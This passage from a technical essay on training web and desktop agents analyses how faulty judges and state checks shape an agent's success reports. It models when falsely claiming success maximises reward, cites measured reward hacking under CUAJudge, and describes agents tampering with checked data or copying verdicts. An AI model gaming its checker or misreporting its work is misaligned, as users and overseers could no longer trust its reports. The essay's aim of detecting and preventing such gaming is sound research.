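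Agents already give up too soon when a website fails. *WAREX* puts a proxy between the agent and the site to delay pages or replace them with errors. On WebArena, network errors reduced an older GPT-4o agent's success rate from 12.4% to 3.7% and its average run from 12.6 steps to 3.2. Agents often declared the task infeasible straight away, when they should have reloaded the page. With the report term, each of those runs would receive *λ* because the agent reported failure and the check confirmed that the task wasn't done, even though the agent was wrong to say it couldn't be done. A designer could require the agent to give a reason for the failure and add the term only if the reason is correct.

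Telling the agent to refresh the page after an error raised its success rate under network errors to 7.1%. The 2026 version of *WAREX* goes beyond prompting and fine-tunes a small model, Qwen3-8B, on runs that recovered from such faults. The model's recovery rate rose by 88.9% in relative terms; for example, a rate of 20% would rise to about 38%. This trains the model to keep trying after a fault, but the abstract doesn't report whether its closing reports became more accurate.

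An agent also needs practice with the opposite problem, a site that shows success when nothing happened. BreakingWeb's forged responses could provide that practice. An easy curriculum lets an agent claim success after acting, without checking the result. With forged responses, an agent that never checks would make false claims in training and lose reward for them.

A reward term based only on success or failure does not cover details of an order such as its quantity and price. The designer could have the agent report each detail in a separate field, and reward each field that matches the order record. The fields should be compulsory, because otherwise the agent can avoid errors by reporting as little as possible.

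### What a faulty checker teaches

The calculations so far assume a perfect checker. The next one illustrates what happens when the checker makes mistakes. It includes only the report term, at the moment when the agent has stopped working and has to decide what to report.

Suppose the agent thinks it succeeded with probability *p*, and the checker has false-positive rate *a* and false-negative rate *b*. Then the chance that the checker accepts this run is

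*p*(1 − *b*) + (1 − *p*)*a* = *a* + *p*(1 − *a* − *b*)

A report of success earns the term if the checker accepts, and a report of failure earns it if the checker rejects. So reporting success pays when the chance of acceptance is above one half. If *a* + *b* is below 1, that means

*p* > (0.5 − *a*) / (1 − *a* − *b*)

With a perfect checker, the agent should report success when it thinks success more likely than not. These are the thresholds for three of the judges tested on Microsoft's 140 runs:

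| Checker | *a* | *b* | Report success if *p* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| WebVoyager's judge, GPT-4o | 0.45 | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| Universal Verifier, GPT-5.2 | 0.01 | 0.32 | 0.73 |
| WebJudge, GPT-5.2 | 0.07 | 0.57 | 1.19 |

With WebVoyager's judge as the reward, an agent that thinks its mug order has a 30% chance of having gone through should still report "order placed" to maximize its expected reward, since the judge will accept the run 54% of the time. With the Universal Verifier, an agent that is 70% sure the order went through should report failure. The last threshold is above 1, so an agent trained with that checker should never report success, however sure it is. The threshold is above 1 whenever a checker rejects more than half of the successful runs. If a checker accepts more than half of the failed runs, the agent should always report success.

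State checks also shift the threshold. A check that rejects 20% of successes, roughly the rate in the WebArena-Lite review, and accepts no failures would put the threshold at about 0.63.

A designer who knows the error rates can correct for them by rewarding the two kinds of matching report differently. To bring the threshold back to 0.5, the reward for a matching report of failure must be (1 + *a* − *b*) / (1 − *a* + *b*) times the reward for a matching report of success. This ratio is about 1.5 for WebVoyager's judge and about one half for the Universal Verifier. When a verifier abstains, the simplest choice is to leave the report term out of the reward for that run.

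The quantity 1 − *a* − *b* also affects how well the agent learns the task itself. Li and colleagues show that the expected learning signal is proportional to this quantity in a simplified setting with one good run and one bad one. The quantity is 0.31 for WebVoyager's judge and 0.67 for the Universal Verifier. Random errors of this sort weaken the signal but don't reverse it, as long as *a* + *b* is below 1.

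A stricter judge can therefore affect an agent's reports more than its learning. OS-Themis's gap-finding stage raised the judge's precision from 85.7% to 92.8% but lowered the share of successes it recognised from 88.4% to 82.3%. The published figures imply that the learning signal rose only from about 0.74 to 0.76. An agent trained with the report term would need to be more confident before claiming success, with the threshold rising from 0.48 to 0.57.

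### Training changes the error rates

All of this assumes that the checker's errors don't depend on how the agent behaves. But some failures are easier to miss than others, and training rewards the ones the checker misses.

Suppose that 80 of an agent's 100 failed runs stop halfway, and 20 end on a page that looks finished. The checker accepts 5% of the first group and 80% of the second, so it accepts 20 of the 100 failures. If training reverses the proportions, so that 80 failures look finished and 20 stop halfway, the same checker accepts 65 of 100, and the best reporting policy is to claim success every time. If the checker accepts only 76% of real successes, a failure that looks finished receives more reward on average than a success.

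Wan and colleagues measured such a shift. While they trained Qwen3-VL-8B, every training run received two verdicts, one from the reward and one from OSWorld's state checks. The table shows how much the pass rate rose over 75 training steps, in percentage points:

| Reward | Rise according to the reward | Rise according to the state checks | Unconfirmed rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| State checks | 16.0 | 16.0 | 0 |
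| SeekJudge | 13.7 | 9.5 | 4.2 |
| OS-Themis | 7.9 | 5.0 | 2.9 |
| CUAJudge | 30.1 | 5.1 | 25.0 |

At the start of training, CUAJudge's pass rate was 7.4 points lower than that of the state checks, but by the end it was 17.7 points higher. Anyone who had compared them only before training would have concluded that CUAJudge was stricter.

Some of the unconfirmed rise may be real, because the state checks also reject good work. When people reviewed 71 cases in which another model judge and the benchmark's checks disagreed, they agreed with the judge in 48. But the agents trained on CUAJudge did no better on the test tasks than those trained on state checks, so most of the 25 points probably didn't reflect skill that carried over to other tasks.

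Xue, Liao and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion about the same judge. They had people review 288 runs from three rounds of training, and CUAJudge's precision was 98%, 89% and 96%. They saw no sign that the agent had learned to exploit it. Their agents got new tasks in every round, whereas Wan and colleagues' agents practised on the same few tasks, which gives an agent more chances to learn which failures the judge accepts as successes. The labels also came from people instead of state checks, and with 96 runs per round a moderate change would be easy to miss. On this evidence, CUAJudge can work well as a reward, but its accuracy should be measured more than once.

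It's therefore worth keeping a different check out of the reward and running it on a sample of the training runs. If the pass rate rises under the reward but not under the other check, people should review recent runs and measure *a* and *b* again. The corrected rewards in the previous section also depend on current values of *a* and *b*.

### Keeping the checker out of the agent's reach

Reward gaming means earning a high reward without doing what the designer wanted. Li and colleagues warn that an agent trained on a model judge may discover screens or actions that the judge misreads. State checks avoid that weakness, but they are just as open to gaming if the agent can change the data they read.

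The general answer is to separate the checker from the agent, as BreakingWeb does. The expected values stay hidden from the agent, and the checker reads the state through a route the agent can't use. This is easier for a web shop, where the orders are on a server, than for a desktop task, where the agent must be able to edit the file the checker inspects. In a desktop task, the designer can hide the expected answer but not the file, so the check has to test the contents thoroughly.

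The agent also must not see the verdict before it writes its report. Otherwise it can earn the report term by copying the verdict, which won't be available when it works for a real user.
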